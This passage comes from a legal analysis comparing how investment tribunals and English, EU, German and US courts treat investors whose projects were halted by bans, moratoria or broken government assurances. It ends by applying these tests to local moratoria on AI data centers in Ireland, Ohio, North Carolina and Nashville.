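Delay was the most damaging behavior. Ontario and Colombia each announced a policy and then failed to do the work needed to clarify investors' position. Quebec passed a short law with a clear boundary and defeated the claim against it, although it treated its permit holders more harshly than Ontario treated Windstream. The comparison suggests an uncomfortable incentive for governments, since one that bans something outright may be safer from claims than one that pauses to study the problem and leaves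 room for projects to return.

The incentive to ban rather than pause is weaker than it looks, because the *Windstream I* tribunal did not hold Ontario liable for the pause itself. Ontario would probably have won if it had funded its studies and reported on them, or if it had admitted after about a year that it would never do them and ended the contract properly. A sudden ban is also risky when a company is already operating or has a firm promise, though Lone Pine was not operating and had no such promise.

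A state can also lose a case because its reasons were improper. In 2024, a tribunal found that Mexico's refusal to approve a seabed phosphate project by Odyssey, an American company, was "an improper and discreditable decision, lacking transparency and candor", rather than a mere administrative error (IISD, *Mexico loses a seabed-mining dispute to a third-party funded claimant*). Mixed motives alone are not enough for a state to lose. Ontario's ministers were thinking about an election as well as the science, but the tribunal in that case still accepted the moratorium because the scientific concern was real.

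Specific commitments mattered less than the earlier cases on letters and contracts would suggest. Windstream had a contract, Eco Oro a concession and Vulcan the 2014 agreements. Lone Pine had only an exploration permit, and it was the only one of the four to lose outright. A commitment therefore probably helps an investor establish liability, but the sums awarded had little to do with how firm the commitment was.

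### Why a breach often yields little money

An investor that proves a breach must still prove what it lost as a result. The tribunal compares the investor's actual position with the position it would have been in if the state had behaved properly. This is fairly simple for a working factory that was closed without warning, because the factory would have stayed open. It is harder for a project that still needed a permit, because the state might have properly refused the permit and left the investor with nothing anyway.

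Suppose a company spends $40 million exploring a deposit where a mine would be worth $500 million after construction costs. The ministry rejects the application without a hearing, which breaches the treaty, and the evidence suggests that the application would have had a 20 percent chance of approval after a fair review. A tribunal that requires approval to have been more likely than not will award nothing for the lost mine. One that compensates for the lost chance will award 20 percent of $500 million, or $100 million. A third might award only the $40 million spent on exploration. If the chance of approval were 60 percent, the first tribunal would award the full $500 million and the second would award $300 million.

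The first approach gives very different results on either side of 50 percent, and it can reward the state for its own misconduct. A government that never finishes a review prevents the investor from showing how it would have ended. Investors argue that the state should bear that uncertainty. But awarding the full value of the mine would leave the company better off than fair treatment would have, since nobody had promised it approval.

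Paying for the chance is the fairest of these approaches, but it requires an estimate of the odds. The *Windstream I* tribunal avoided guessing by using the prices of early-stage wind projects, which already reflect the risk that a project will never get its permits. The small award in *Bilcon* likewise covered a lost opportunity rather than the value of a working quarry. Eco Oro received nothing, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that Colombia had treated it unfairly for years, unless its chance of getting a license was close to zero.

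*Crystallex* shows that a project can be worth a great deal before it opens. The company won more than $1 billion over a deposit it never mined, though it also had the ministry's letter about the permit and a finding of expropriation. The closer a state has come to granting the final approval, the harder it is for the state to argue that the project might have failed anyway.

*Legacy Vulcan* only partly fits the pattern. The tribunal awarded damages for just one breach, the closure of a site that was already producing. But one might have expected more than $15.8 million for a working quarry, and the company's application to annul the damages ruling suggests that it also considers the award too low.

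The gap between claims and awards also exaggerates how badly investors do, because claimants choose their own opening figure and have good reason to choose a high one. A company that asks for $1.5 billion and gets $15 million has recovered 1 percent of its claim, but that percentage is a poor guide to its actual loss. Windstream recovered only about 5 percent of its claim, but it did rather well relative to its sunk costs, which the first tribunal thought barely exceeded its CAD 6 million deposit, if they exceeded it at all.

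| Case | What the state did | Result | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Windstream I* (2016) | Ontario imposed a moratorium on offshore wind | FET breach for the limbo that followed; no expropriation | About CAD 25 million of about CAD 475 million |
| *Windstream II* (2026) | Ontario kept the moratorium; a public body ended the contract | No breach | Nothing; the claim was for CAD 291 million to CAD 333 million |
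| *Lone Pine* (2022) | Quebec revoked permits under the St. Lawrence by statute | No breach; Haigh dissented | Nothing; the first claim was for CAD 250 million |
| *Eco Oro* (2021 and 2024) | Colombia banned mining in the *páramos* | FET breach, with Sands dissenting; no expropriation, with Grigera Naón dissenting | Nothing of about $696 million |
| *Red Eagle* (2024) | The same ban | No breach, by majority | Nothing |
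| *Galway Gold*, later *Montauk Metals* (2024) | The same ban | Claim failed | Nothing |
| *Odyssey* (2024) | Mexico refused to approve a seabed mine | FET breach | $37.1 million of more than $1.3 billion |
| *Legacy Vulcan* (2026) | Mexico closed one quarry and blocked another | Several NAFTA breaches, by a split tribunal | $15.8 million of at least $1.5 billion |

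## How national courts protect reliance on government assurances

After Germany brought forward its exit from nuclear power in 2011, the Swedish company Vattenfall claimed about €4.6 billion in an ICSID arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty, according to Wilhelm and Grittmann (2016). E.ON and RWE had to close the same kind of plants under the same law, but as German companies they could sue only in Germany.

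Most companies that lose a project to a regulatory halt are domestic, like E.ON and RWE, and have to rely on national courts. These courts have their own rules on broken assurances. They can cancel the measure and let the project continue, which investment tribunals seldom do, but they are often less willing to award money. Foreign investors can use national courts too, as Vattenfall did.

### England: from a hearing to a "home for life"

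English courts at first protected only the expectation of a fair procedure. In a 1983 case, Hong Kong's government had promised to interview illegal immigrants from Macau and treat each case on its merits. The judges required the government to interview the immigrant who had sued, but did not grant a right to stay. When a later judge suggested that courts could also protect the promised benefit itself, the Court of Appeal called the idea "heresy".

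The same court accepted the idea in *Coughlan* (1999). A road accident had left Ms. Coughlan severely disabled. Her health authority wanted to close the hospital where she lived, so it moved her and seven other patients to a new facility, Mardon House, and assured them it would be their "home for life" (Legal Action Group's *R v North and East Devon Health Authority ex p Coughlan* gives the facts). The authority later decided to close Mardon House too. The court held that breaking the promise would be so unfair as to amount to an abuse of power.

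The *Coughlan* judges described three ways a court might respond to a broken assurance (Young (2021), in *Stuck at a Crossroad*). The court may require the authority only to consider its old policy before changing course. It may require a procedure, such as consultation. Or it may protect the promised benefit, by weighing fairness to the individual against the public reasons for the change.

A company whose project has stopped usually wants the benefit it was promised. English judges protect that benefit mainly when the promise was clear, unqualified and made to one person or a small group. In *Coughlan*, the judges said a promise to eight patients had "the character of a contract". Lord Justice Laws later said the group should be small because people in a large class may have conflicting interests, and because the larger the class, the more likely it is that a wider public interest will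 justify the change. He also thought judges were poorly placed to review general policy, because a ruling could affect many people who are not before the court.

English law is more generous to claimants than treaty law in one respect. Young explains that a claimant does not strictly need to have relied on the promise, although reliance makes it harder for the authority to justify breaking it. The authority must usually show good reasons for doing so. But a promise creates no legitimate expectation if it was beyond the legal powers of the whole public body, not just those of the official who made it.

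Courts do not always enforce even a clear promise made to a particular person. In *Bibi* (2001), a London council that had misunderstood its legal duty promised a homeless family permanent housing within eighteen months. The Court of Appeal agreed that the family had a legitimate expectation, but ordered the council only to take the promise into account when it allocated homes. Giving the family the next suitable home would have put them ahead of others on the waiting list.

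Judges have also read letters from regulators narrowly. One company argued that a comfort letter from Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, committed Ofgem to consent to a claim for certain costs. The judge thought the letter was more about timing than substance, according to Mondaq's *A high standard is applied before court will hold public bodies to*. The tribunal in *Crystallex* read the Venezuelan ministry's letter more generously.

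### *Solar Century*: a closing date is not a promise

Developers of large British solar farms had a published closing date for a support scheme rather than a promise made to them individually. Under the scheme, called the Renewables Obligation, accredited power plants received certificates they could sell to electricity suppliers. The government said repeatedly that the scheme would stay open to new plants until March 2017. In May 2014 it proposed closing the scheme two years early for solar plants larger than five megawatts. It had expected about 900 megawatts of large-scale solar by 2017, but now thought there could be 3,200 megawatts by March 2015.

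Four solar companies challenged the decision in the High Court and lost (*Solar Century Holdings Ltd & Ors v Secretary of State for Energy*, 2014). Mr. Justice Green accepted that the government's statements had been clear and repeated. But in 2011 the Treasury had published a cap on spending under such schemes, and Green held that every developer must have known about it. Developers could expect, at most, that the scheme would stay open unless spending threatened the cap. Green would have allowed the early closure even if the companies' expectation had been firmer, because closing early protected the budget, left money for other technologies and saved each consumer £2 to £5 a year.

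The companies' best argument came from the Treasury document, under which the government would maintain support for "existing investments" where it had said it would. The companies thought this covered projects they were already building, but the judges confined it to plants that already had accreditation. The companies' reading was plausible, since a developer has to invest long before accreditation. The cap is a better answer to their claim, because it gave them advance notice of what might end the scheme early.

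The Court of Appeal agreed with the result in 2016. Lord Justice Floyd said that an end date does not by itself guarantee that a policy will last until then, because the government may change its policy when it has rational grounds. Gowling WLG's *Solar Century v Secretary of State* points out that, in practice, a company may have to search other departments' documents for a qualification before it can rely on a clear statement. According to PV Tech's *UK solar developers lose case against government cuts*, Solarcentury and another developer complained that the government could now use the cap selectively against particular technologies.

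The government did protect some unfinished projects by giving developers an extra year if they could show that they had made a significant commitment by May 13, 2014, the day it announced the plan. The companies objected that this deadline had passed before they knew about it. The government replied that a later date would have started a "gold rush" of new projects, costing £110 million to £120 million a year. Green found the deadline modestly retrospective but fair. The Court of Appeal found that it was not retrospective, because the order did not take away anything that a developer already had (Monckton Chambers' *Levy Control Framework trumps “certainty” of Renewables Obligation closure date* (2016)).

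### *Breyer*: signed contracts as property

Rooftop solar companies did better against the same ministry because they claimed for lost property, not just for a broken expectation. From April 2010, a feed-in tariff paid owners of small solar systems up to 43.3 pence per kilowatt-hour for 25 years. The ministry had indicated that new systems could get this rate until April 2012 and that it would not make retrospective changes. On October 20, 2011, the minister told parliament that there was "no question of anybody's investment being undermined".

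Eleven days later the ministry proposed to cut the rate to 21 pence. The lower rate would apply from April 2012 to any system that became eligible on or after December 12, 2011, six weeks after the proposal. In January 2012 the Court of Appeal held that this plan would be unlawful, and the ministry never carried it out. But by then companies had abandoned many installations that they could not finish in time. Nineteen of the companies claimed about £195 million under the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects a person's "possessions".

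In *Department for Energy and Climate Change and Breyer Group PLC* (2015), the Court of Appeal mainly had to decide which contracts counted as possessions. One claimant, HomeSun, had not yet installed the solar systems for 1,974 leases signed by both sides. Only the customer had signed another 1,774, and HomeSun had sent out 5,703 more. The court treated the fully signed leases as possessions. It did not protect leases that HomeSun only hoped to conclude, and it left open whether some of those signed only by customers were already binding.

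HomeSun's lawyers argued that anyone buying the company would have paid something for the likely contracts too. Lord Dyson, who gave the judgment, thought this made economic sense, but he followed the European Court of Human Rights, which does not protect future income that a business has yet to secure. A legitimate expectation could not change this result, because it had to attach to property that the company already had.

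The ministry also objected that it had only consulted on a proposal, and that if a proposal could breach property rights, almost any government consultation might lead to a claim. Lord Dyson answered that a proposal can interfere with property if it has a serious practical effect, and the judges had to assume that the ministry had intended this one to stop installations. He thought governments could easily justify most proposals, but this ministry could not justify its own because it had encouraged companies to invest, promised no retrospective cuts and expected to save about £1.6 billion. It could have paid claims of £100 million or £200 million and kept most of that saving.

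The judges in *Breyer* ruled on assumed facts and left each company to prove its losses at trial. The ruling still matters because English public law does not normally award damages for a broken legitimate expectation. Courts usually set the decision aside or order the authority to reconsider it, which is little use to a company that has already canceled its orders. *Breyer* allows companies to seek compensation, but only if they had property at stake.

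*Breyer* and *Solar Century* had different results but can be reconciled fairly easily. The companies in both cases had unfinished projects, but those in *Solar Century* challenged the policy and did not ask the court to treat their contracts as possessions. The ministry had also behaved better in *Solar Century*, since it considered unfinished projects and gave some of them another year.

Owning property does not guarantee compensation either. The owners of Upp, a British broadband company, had to sell it under a government order and received much less than they had invested. Two courts dismissed their claim for damages, and in January 2026 they applied to the UK Supreme Court (2026).

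### The European Union: precise assurances and the prudent trader

European Union law protects legitimate expectations too, and national governments must respect them when they act under EU law, for example by subsidizing renewable energy under an EU directive. A company claiming this protection has to show that a public authority gave it precise, unconditional and consistent assurances. Its claim fails if a prudent and well-informed trader could have foreseen the change in policy.

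The assurance must come from an authority with the power to give it. EU governments generally need the European Commission's approval for state aid, so their promise of a subsidy may not be enough. For this reason, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected a claim by FVE Holýšov and 28 other investors in Czech solar power in 2021. According to Lexxion's *Legitimate Expectations and the “Right” to State Aid*, only the EU institutions could have created the expectation the investors claimed. The *Micula* tribunal, by contrast, ordered Romania to pay compensation for withdrawing incentives that conflicted with the same state aid rules.

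Italian solar producers seemed to have a stronger case, because many had twenty-year contracts with the state-owned GSE. Producers and a trade federation, Anie, challenged the 2014 tariff cuts in a Rome court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

The Court of Justice found in April 2021 that neither the directive nor the protection of legitimate expectations prohibited the cuts. According to the University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2021.87* (2021), the court reasoned that the Italian scheme allowed for adjustments and one-sided changes, that the cuts affected only payments not yet due, and that the producers could not use the Energy Charter Treaty against their own country. The court had taken a similar view in 2019, when it held that prudent companies could have predicted that Italy might revise or even end its solar support, as Deloitte explains.

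The majority in *Greentech v. Italy* had reached the opposite result on the same tariff cuts. A foreign investor could therefore win compensation for a cut while an Italian competitor got nothing, although other tribunals dismissed similar claims. The results differed partly because the judges and the arbitrators were answering different questions. The Court of Justice had to decide whether EU law prohibited the cut, and a ruling that it did could have forced Italy to keep paying every producer the old tariff. The arbitrators could leave the cut in place and order Italy to compensate only the investors who brought the claim.

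The Court of Justice's emphasis on the reservation is mostly convincing, because a company that signs a contract allowing changes can't claim that the terms were fixed. But a producer could fairly reply that a power to adjust a contract doesn't necessarily include the power to cut its main benefit. The reservation also makes it easy for governments to avoid being held to their assurances, since they can advertise a twenty-year tariff and put the right to change it in the standard terms.

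Courts may uphold even a very sudden change in policy. In July 2015 the British government, then still bound by EU law, removed a tax exemption for renewable electricity almost immediately. It expected to save about £4 billion by the end of the parliament, according to Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal gives guidance on scope of EU law principle* (2016). The power company Infinis argued that it could not have foreseen the removal, but the English Court of Appeal upheld the government's decision.

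The Court of Justice often leaves the final assessment to national judges. In a 2024 case, it accepted that Italy could replace tradable green certificates with a tariff and require producers to sign new agreements with GSE. But the University of Copenhagen's *MRF 2024.74* (2024) notes that an Italian court still had to check whether Italy had respected the producers' legitimate expectations.

### Germany: fourteen weeks of protected investment

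Germany's nuclear companies relied on acts of parliament. A 2002 law gave each nuclear plant a fixed allowance of electricity it could still produce, which its owner could transfer to another plant. In December 2010 a new government extended the plants' lives by an average of twelve years and increased the allowances. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the same government announced a moratorium, and that summer parliament withdrew the extra allowances and set a closing date for each plant, the last at the end of 2022.

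E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. Their compensation claims came to about €19 billion, according to a newspaper estimate cited by Clean Energy Wire. Vattenfall had to show that it was entitled to complain, because it belonged to the Swedish state and constitutional rights normally protect people from governments. The judges made an exception because of the constitution's openness to European law.

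The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016) describe Germany's accelerated nuclear phase-out as mostly compatible with the constitution. Parliament was regulating how the owners could use their plants. This was not expropriation, which in German law requires the state to acquire the property. Parliament could also withdraw the additional electricity output it had allowed the plants in 2010. An investment tribunal might have decided the expropriation question differently, since indirect expropriation does not require the state to gain anything.

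The judges nonetheless found two faults in the law. The closing dates left RWE and Vattenfall unable to use substantial parts of their 2002 allowances in their own plants. Parliament had offered those allowances as part of the original phase-out compromise, so the companies' reliance on them deserved special protection.

Parliament had also provided nothing for companies that invested in their plants because of the 2010 extension. The judges protected only investments made between December 8, 2010, when parliament adopted the extension, and March 16, 2011, when the environment ministry gave notice of the moratorium. In a passage quoted in Sustainable Energy Law (2016), they wrote that operators were "entitled to feel encouraged" to invest and did not have to expect a reversal before the next election.

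A company that had replaced a generator in January 2011 to keep a plant running for another twelve years could therefore seek some compensation for the wasted cost, but not for the profits of those years. The period in which such spending qualified lasted only fourteen weeks, so few companies can have spent much in it, but the principle is broad. The court protected reliance on a general law, even though Parliament had made no promise to any particular company and the judges accepted that the opposing public interest was very strong.

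The Federal Constitutional Court gave parliament until June 30, 2018, to correct the law. Parliament passed an amendment that year, but in 2020 the court held that it had never taken effect and that the violation continued. In March 2021 the government and four companies agreed on a settlement of about €2.4 billion. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million. Vattenfall also gave up its treaty claim.

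Vattenfall's payment and nearly all of RWE's covered electricity from the 2002 allowances that they could no longer produce in their own plants, so most of this money did not compensate anyone for relying on the 2010 extension. Vattenfall recovered about 31 percent of its original treaty claim, far more than investors usually obtained in the disputes over bans and moratoria. Its arbitration may have put pressure on the government, but RWE also received a large sum for the same kind of loss without a treaty claim.

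### The United States: permits and vested rights

American law has no general doctrine of legitimate expectations. When a city or county halts a building project, the developer usually relies on state law about vested rights, meaning the right to finish a project under the old rules. In most states the developer needs a valid permit and must have spent substantial sums in good faith before the rules changed. A company that hurries to pour concrete because it knows a ban is coming may not meet the good-faith requirement.

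States disagree about when the right begins. In *Avco* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a developer had no vested right because it had no building permits when a new coastal law took effect. The developer had already spent more than $2 million preparing land for housing near the coast, with official approval for the subdivision and the grading. In Washington state, a developer can keep the rules in force on the day it files a complete application for a building permit, even if it has not started to build. Washington's rule is easier to apply, but it also lets developers build under outdated rules by filing early.

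California's legislature later let cities sign development agreements that freeze a project's rules for years. These agreements work much like the stabilization clauses in investment contracts, and companies can obtain them without a treaty.

Violating a developer's vested right can cost a government millions of dollars. In 1985 the town of Orangetown, New York, issued a permit for an industrial building, then revoked it after residents objected. By then the developer had spent more than $4 million. In 1996 New York's highest court upheld an order requiring the town to restore the permit and pay the developer about $5.1 million in damages.

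But the permit has to be valid. New York City officials once misread a zoning map and approved a 31-story apartment building in a part of Manhattan with a 19-story limit. The building was nearly finished when the city noticed, and the developer eventually had to remove the top twelve floors. This rule matters when neighbors sue over an approval. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout* (2026) mentions one such case, in which courts voided the approvals for a proposed data center campus in Virginia in 2025.

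### Why estoppel rarely binds the American government

A company that relied only on an official's word might argue estoppel, but this seldom works against the federal government. In *Merrill* (1947), a federal agency's local representatives told Idaho farmers that it would insure their whole wheat crop. The farmers did not know that a published regulation excluded most of the crop. After a drought destroyed it, the Supreme Court held that the farmers could not recover their losses, because anyone dealing with the government has to check that its agents are acting within their authority.

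The Supreme Court went further in *Richmond* (1990). A retired Navy welder had asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension, and an official gave him out-of-date information that led him to lose six months of payments, worth $3,993. The Court refused to order the government to pay, because the Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only if Congress has authorized it. The Court has never upheld estoppel against the federal government, but it has not ruled it out entirely.

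The rule that an official's mistaken assurance does not bind the government is harsh on people who asked the right office and believed the answer. The argument for the rule is that if officials could bind the government by mistake, they could in effect change the law. English judges accept much the same argument when a promise exceeds the powers of the whole public body, but they protect people who were given a lawful promise, as Ms. Coughlan was.

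US federal agencies must consider people who relied on an old policy when they change it. In *Regents* (2020), the Supreme Court set aside the government's decision to end protection from deportation for immigrants who had arrived as children, partly because officials had not considered how much those people depended on it. The ruling left the government free to try again with better reasons, and an English court may also allow this.

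### *Winstar*: a contract that moves the risk

Companies are much better protected if the assurance is part of a contract. *United States v. Winstar* (1996) arose from the collapse of many American savings banks in the early 1980s. Regulators did not want to pay off all the depositors, so they persuaded healthier banks to take over the failed ones. Glendale Federal, for instance, acquired a Florida bank whose liabilities exceeded its assets by $734 million.

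Under ordinary rules, this would have made Glendale insolvent too. Regulators therefore agreed that the buyers could count the shortfall as an asset, called goodwill, and write it off gradually, over forty years in Glendale's case. Congress ended this treatment by law in 1989. Two of the three banks in the case then no longer had enough capital, and regulators soon seized them. Glendale had to raise new money to survive.

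The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the government was liable for breach of contract. The government argued that it could not have given up Congress's power to change banking law unless it had said so unmistakably. Justice Souter, writing for a plurality, answered that the contracts left that power intact and settled who would bear the loss if Congress used it. Souter thought it would have been "madness" for the banks to accept these deals if the government could withdraw the accounting treatment the next day without paying.

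The government also invoked the rule that, as a party to a contract, it is not liable for the effects of general laws. Souter did not apply this rule because the 1989 law was largely aimed at the government's own contracts. Three other justices reached the same result on different grounds, as they thought the government's promise had been unmistakable. The two dissenters would have left the loss with the banks. An appeals court set aside Glendale's first award of $909 million, but Glendale eventually won about $381 million.

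Four years later the Supreme Court applied contract law to a halted energy project. Mobil and Marathon had paid the government about $156 million for leases to explore for oil off North Carolina. The leases required them to get further approvals. In 1990 Congress barred officials from approving the companies' plans for at least thirteen months. The court held that the government had repudiated the leases and had to return the money, even if the companies would never have received the approvals or found oil.

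The companies got back only what they had paid, not the value of an oil field. But they did not have to prove that officials would have approved the project, which was the problem that ruined Eco Oro's treaty claim. A company with an ordinary permit or a general subsidy can't normally rely on these cases. American courts presume that a statute states a policy, which a later Congress may change, and does not create a contract.

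### The four systems compared

The table leaves out constitutional claims for taken property, which follow separate rules in the United States.

| Legal system | Assurance that counts | Effect of a general change in the law | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | A clear, unqualified promise to one person or a small group | Usually defeats the expectation; courts cannot strike down an act of parliament | The court sets the decision aside or orders a new one; damages require a property right |
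| European Union | A precise assurance from an authority with the power to give it | Defeats the expectation if a prudent trader could have foreseen the change | National courts refuse to apply the unlawful measure |
| Germany | A law that encouraged investment in existing property can be enough | Parliament may change course but may owe a transition or compensation | The Constitutional Court orders parliament to correct the law |
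| United States | A valid permit followed by spending, or a contract | Usually does not stop a project with vested rights; may breach a contract | The right to finish the project; damages or a refund under a contract |

German courts are the most willing to protect reliance on a general law, though only for a short period and mainly for wasted costs. The American rules depend more on formalities. A developer with a valid permit and a half-finished building may be better protected in the United States than anywhere else, but one that relied on a senior official's letter may have no protection. English courts give such a letter more weight, but the only remedy might be to send the decision back to the official who made it.

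In the earlier example, the owner of a waste plant had a signed letter promising ten years of operation, but a new minister revoked its permit after three. If the owner were an English company, the letter would bring the case close to *Coughlan*, and the minister would need good reasons for breaking a promise to a single company. Even if the minister had them, the company could still claim compensation for its existing business by the route used in *Breyer*. A German company could argue that it built the plant in justified reliance on the state, which must at least compensate it for its wasted costs. EU law would help only if the permit fell within its scope. In most American states the company could probably defend the finished building against new zoning rules, but the letter would add little, and an environmental permit might contain its own terms for revocation.

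The results would change if the legislature banned all such plants. The English company could ask a court to declare the act incompatible with human rights but not to strike it down, and the declaration would not oblige Parliament to change the act or pay compensation. The German company could challenge the law itself. The American company's best hope would be a contract like Glendale's, signed before it built the plant.

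## How the tests apply to halted data centers

The largest new data centers train and run AI models. National and state governments have mostly encouraged these projects, but cities and counties, where residents object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills, have made many of the decisions to stop them. The law firm Quinn Emanuel cites a count of at least 48 American projects, worth $156 billion, that local opposition blocked or stalled in 2025.

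Developers have challenged several data center halts in American courts, with mixed results. No foreign investor appears to have brought a treaty claim over such a halt, but the awards on mines and wind farms give a fairly good idea of how a tribunal would treat one.

### What governments have promised

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, that told federal agencies to speed up reviews and permits for large projects, including AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. Like most executive orders, it ends with a disclaimer that it creates no right enforceable against the United States. A developer could cite the order as evidence of federal policy, but hardly as a promise. Federal agencies also can't grant local zoning approval, which many of the halted projects lacked.

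State tax incentives are more definite. At least 36 states offered one for data centers in 2025, and Virginia's costs an estimated $1.6 billion a year in lost revenue, according to Quinn Emanuel. Virginia exempts data center equipment from sales tax until at least 2035. To qualify, a company must sign a memorandum of understanding with the state's economic development agency and commit to a certain level of investment and number of jobs. The exemption comes from a general law, but the memorandum names the company, much like the certificates in *Micula v. Romania*.

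The European Commission launched InvestAI in February 2025 to mobilize €200 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", AI data centers with more than 100,000 advanced processors. These amounts are fundraising targets, and no company is promised anything until it signs a funding agreement.

Britain's AI Growth Zones, announced in January 2025, are particular places where the government offers developers help with planning and grid connections. It has also proposed cheaper electricity in some of them. A developer still needs planning permission and a grid connection, so by designating a zone the government encourages projects but does not approve them.

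In February 2026 India's finance minister proposed a much longer commitment, a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that sell cloud services to customers worldwide from Indian data centers. The fixed end date resembles the 25-year tariffs in Spain's solar decree, and tribunals could disagree about it as they did about those tariffs. Investors relying on India's new treaty with Israel might be unable to make the argument at all, because that treaty excludes taxation altogether.

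| Promise | Form | What an investor could expect from it |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order on permits | Instruction to federal agencies | Very little |
| InvestAI | Funding target | Very little before a funding agreement |
| AI Growth Zones | Policy for named areas | Perhaps a fair procedure, but no right to build |
| India's tax holiday | Proposal for a general law | Nothing firm until enacted; then uncertain, as with feed-in tariffs |
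| Virginia's tax exemption | General law with an agreement for each company | The tax benefit, on the agreed terms |
| A city's zoning certificate | Permit for one project | The permitted use, subject to its conditions |

Only the certificate covers whether a company may build on a particular site, so a company can have a firm tax agreement but no assurance that it will be able to open.

### Dublin, Singapore, Illinois and the 2026 ballot

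Ireland attracted data centers with a low corporate tax rate and generous investment allowances. In 2021 its energy regulator effectively froze new grid connections around Dublin. The freeze lasted until December 2025, when conditions replaced it. A new data center must now have enough generation or battery storage on site to match the power it can draw from the grid. It must also get 80 percent of its annual demand from renewable sources, but has six years to reach that level.

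Site owners in Dublin waited four years, a long time given that Ontario's moratorium had lasted only about fifteen months when Windstream's project became impossible to finance. But Windstream had a signed contract to sell its electricity, while a company with only a site in Dublin had tax incentives that never included a grid connection. Ireland also eventually wrote the missing rules, which Ontario failed to do.

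Singapore paused new data centers in 2019 because of their energy use, after years of offering operators incentives. It began to lift the pause in 2022 but now approves few projects and requires them to meet strict efficiency standards. An operator that hoped to expand lost an opportunity, but the pause did not close its existing centers.

In February 2026 Governor Pritzker of Illinois announced a two-year suspension of tax incentives for new data centers, starting July 1. A company that was still looking for land had more than four months' notice and could go to another state. The suspension would be much harder to defend if Illinois applied it to a center that had already qualified for them.

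American voters have been more restrictive toward data centers than many of their governments. On November 3, 2026, they took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Ballotpedia figures that Giella (2026) reports in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped them. Some of the new limits could conflict with permits those cities had already issued. Under international law, a state is responsible for what its cities do, so it could not defend against a treaty claim by arguing that local voters had chosen the ban.

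### Lordstown: an application that came too early

Bristolville 25 Developer bought land in Lordstown, Ohio, in February 2025 and planned four three-story data centers in an industrial zone. In October it sent the village a draft site plan. The next day the zoning administrator replied that a ban was pending before the village council and that the review could not start until the council decided. The council adopted the ban two weeks later. In January 2026 it replaced the ban with a moratorium, which it later extended to the end of the year.

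The company asked the Ohio Supreme Court to make the village process its plan under the old rules. It relied on a 1960 case in which the court held that an owner gains a right to a building permit when they apply for it. In October 2026 the court unanimously refused, according to Court News Ohio's *Village Can Reject Data Center Construction Application After Moratorium Imposed* (2026). In Lordstown a developer can apply for a zoning permit only after the village engineer and other officials have reviewed the site plan and the planning commission has approved it. Bristolville had only begun that process, so it had not filed the kind of application that the 1960 rule protects.

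The ruling gives villages considerable control over timing. If officials must finish a review before a developer can apply, they can delay the review until the council passes a ban. Bristolville could fairly complain that the village refused to start the review. But it learned of the proposed ban a day after it submitted the plan, and it had no village approval to rely on. Another developer, K-Nova, has petitioned the same court over an 18-month moratorium in the village of Commercial Point, as Scioto Post reports in *Data Center Developer K-Nova Sues Commercial Point in Ohio Supreme Court*.

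### Chatham County: $11 million and an exemption

On February 11, 2026, commissioners in Chatham County, North Carolina, approved a twelve-month moratorium on permits for data centers and cryptocurrency mining (Chatham County, 2026). Eco TIP West, a land developer, wanted to build a 750-megawatt data center there on land zoned for heavy industry. Interest in that site prompted the moratorium, according to the online list *North Carolina Moratoria*.

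Eco TIP sued, saying it had invested $11 million and already had vested rights, as North State Journal reports in *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026). Eco TIP's *Complaint* (2026) also cites the state's "permit choice" statute, which lets an applicant keep the rules in force when it applied. A state judge exempted the company from the moratorium, according to Law360's *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*.

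North Carolina's statute on moratoria probably explains much of the result. Unless there is an imminent threat to health or safety, a moratorium does not apply to a project if the developer has spent substantial sums on it in good-faith reliance on a valid approval. Spending $11 million would not be enough by itself, because the developer must have spent the money after an approval and because of it. The project was meant to serve cryptocurrency miners, but the rule is the same whatever the servers are used for.

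The statute may also discourage other counties from adopting moratoriums. Forsyth County, in the same state, rejected one after its attorney warned of legal challenges, as Laissle (2026) reports in *Forsyth rejects data center moratorium proposal over legal concerns*.

### Nashville: a $23 million site and an unclear right

DC BLOX, an Atlanta company, bought a site next to the Nashville Zoo for $23 million in July 2026. On July 21 the Metro Council paused data center permits until December 1, Nashville Scene reported, and adopted strict new rules that do not allow a data center on the site. Two weeks later the council voted 27 to 5 for a proposal to acquire the land by eminent domain, a power to buy property without the owner's consent, according to CoStar News' *Nashville uses eminent domain to block data center near zoo* (2026). The city would have to pay for the land if it used that power,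 but not merely for changing the zoning.

DC BLOX sued in federal court, alleging that the city treated it unequally by continuing to review another data center application while stopping work on the company's own, according to Techstrong.it. In October the judge refused to block the moratorium and dismissed the suit, finding it unclear what rights the company thought the city had taken (Byrom (2026), in *DC Blox Lawsuit Thrown Out By Judge, Preliminary Injunction Denied*). Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* describes the dismissal as without prejudice, so the company can sue again. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that a moratorium like Nashville's is lawful against every developer.

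City officials disagreed about which rules applied, according to Focal News' *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026). Joel Hargis, the zoning administrator, thought Tennessee law required the city to use the old rules, because DC BLOX had submitted floor plans on July 17, before the new ones existed. The old rules had no category for data centers, so he had treated the building first as an office and then as a warehouse. Courtney Johnston, a council member, objected that a company could then "draw a snowman on a piece of paper" and claim a vested right.

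On December 3 the Board of Zoning Appeals ruled that the company could not proceed under the old rules (Montesinos, 2026, *Nashville Zoo gets zoning victory in fight against proposed data center*). Johnston is right that a rule protecting applications needs some test of whether an application is complete. Without one, a developer could file a few drawings as soon as it heard about a ban. Her example is exaggerated, though, since the company had submitted floor plans.

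### Trenton: permits, construction and then a vote

Prologis, an American property company, has a stronger case against Trenton, Ohio. The city changed its zoning in 2025 to allow data centers in the relevant industrial district. It began approving the company's plans that September and issued a zoning certificate in December. A neighbor appealed against the site plan in April 2026. The city kept issuing permits while the appeal was pending, and the appeal failed in June.

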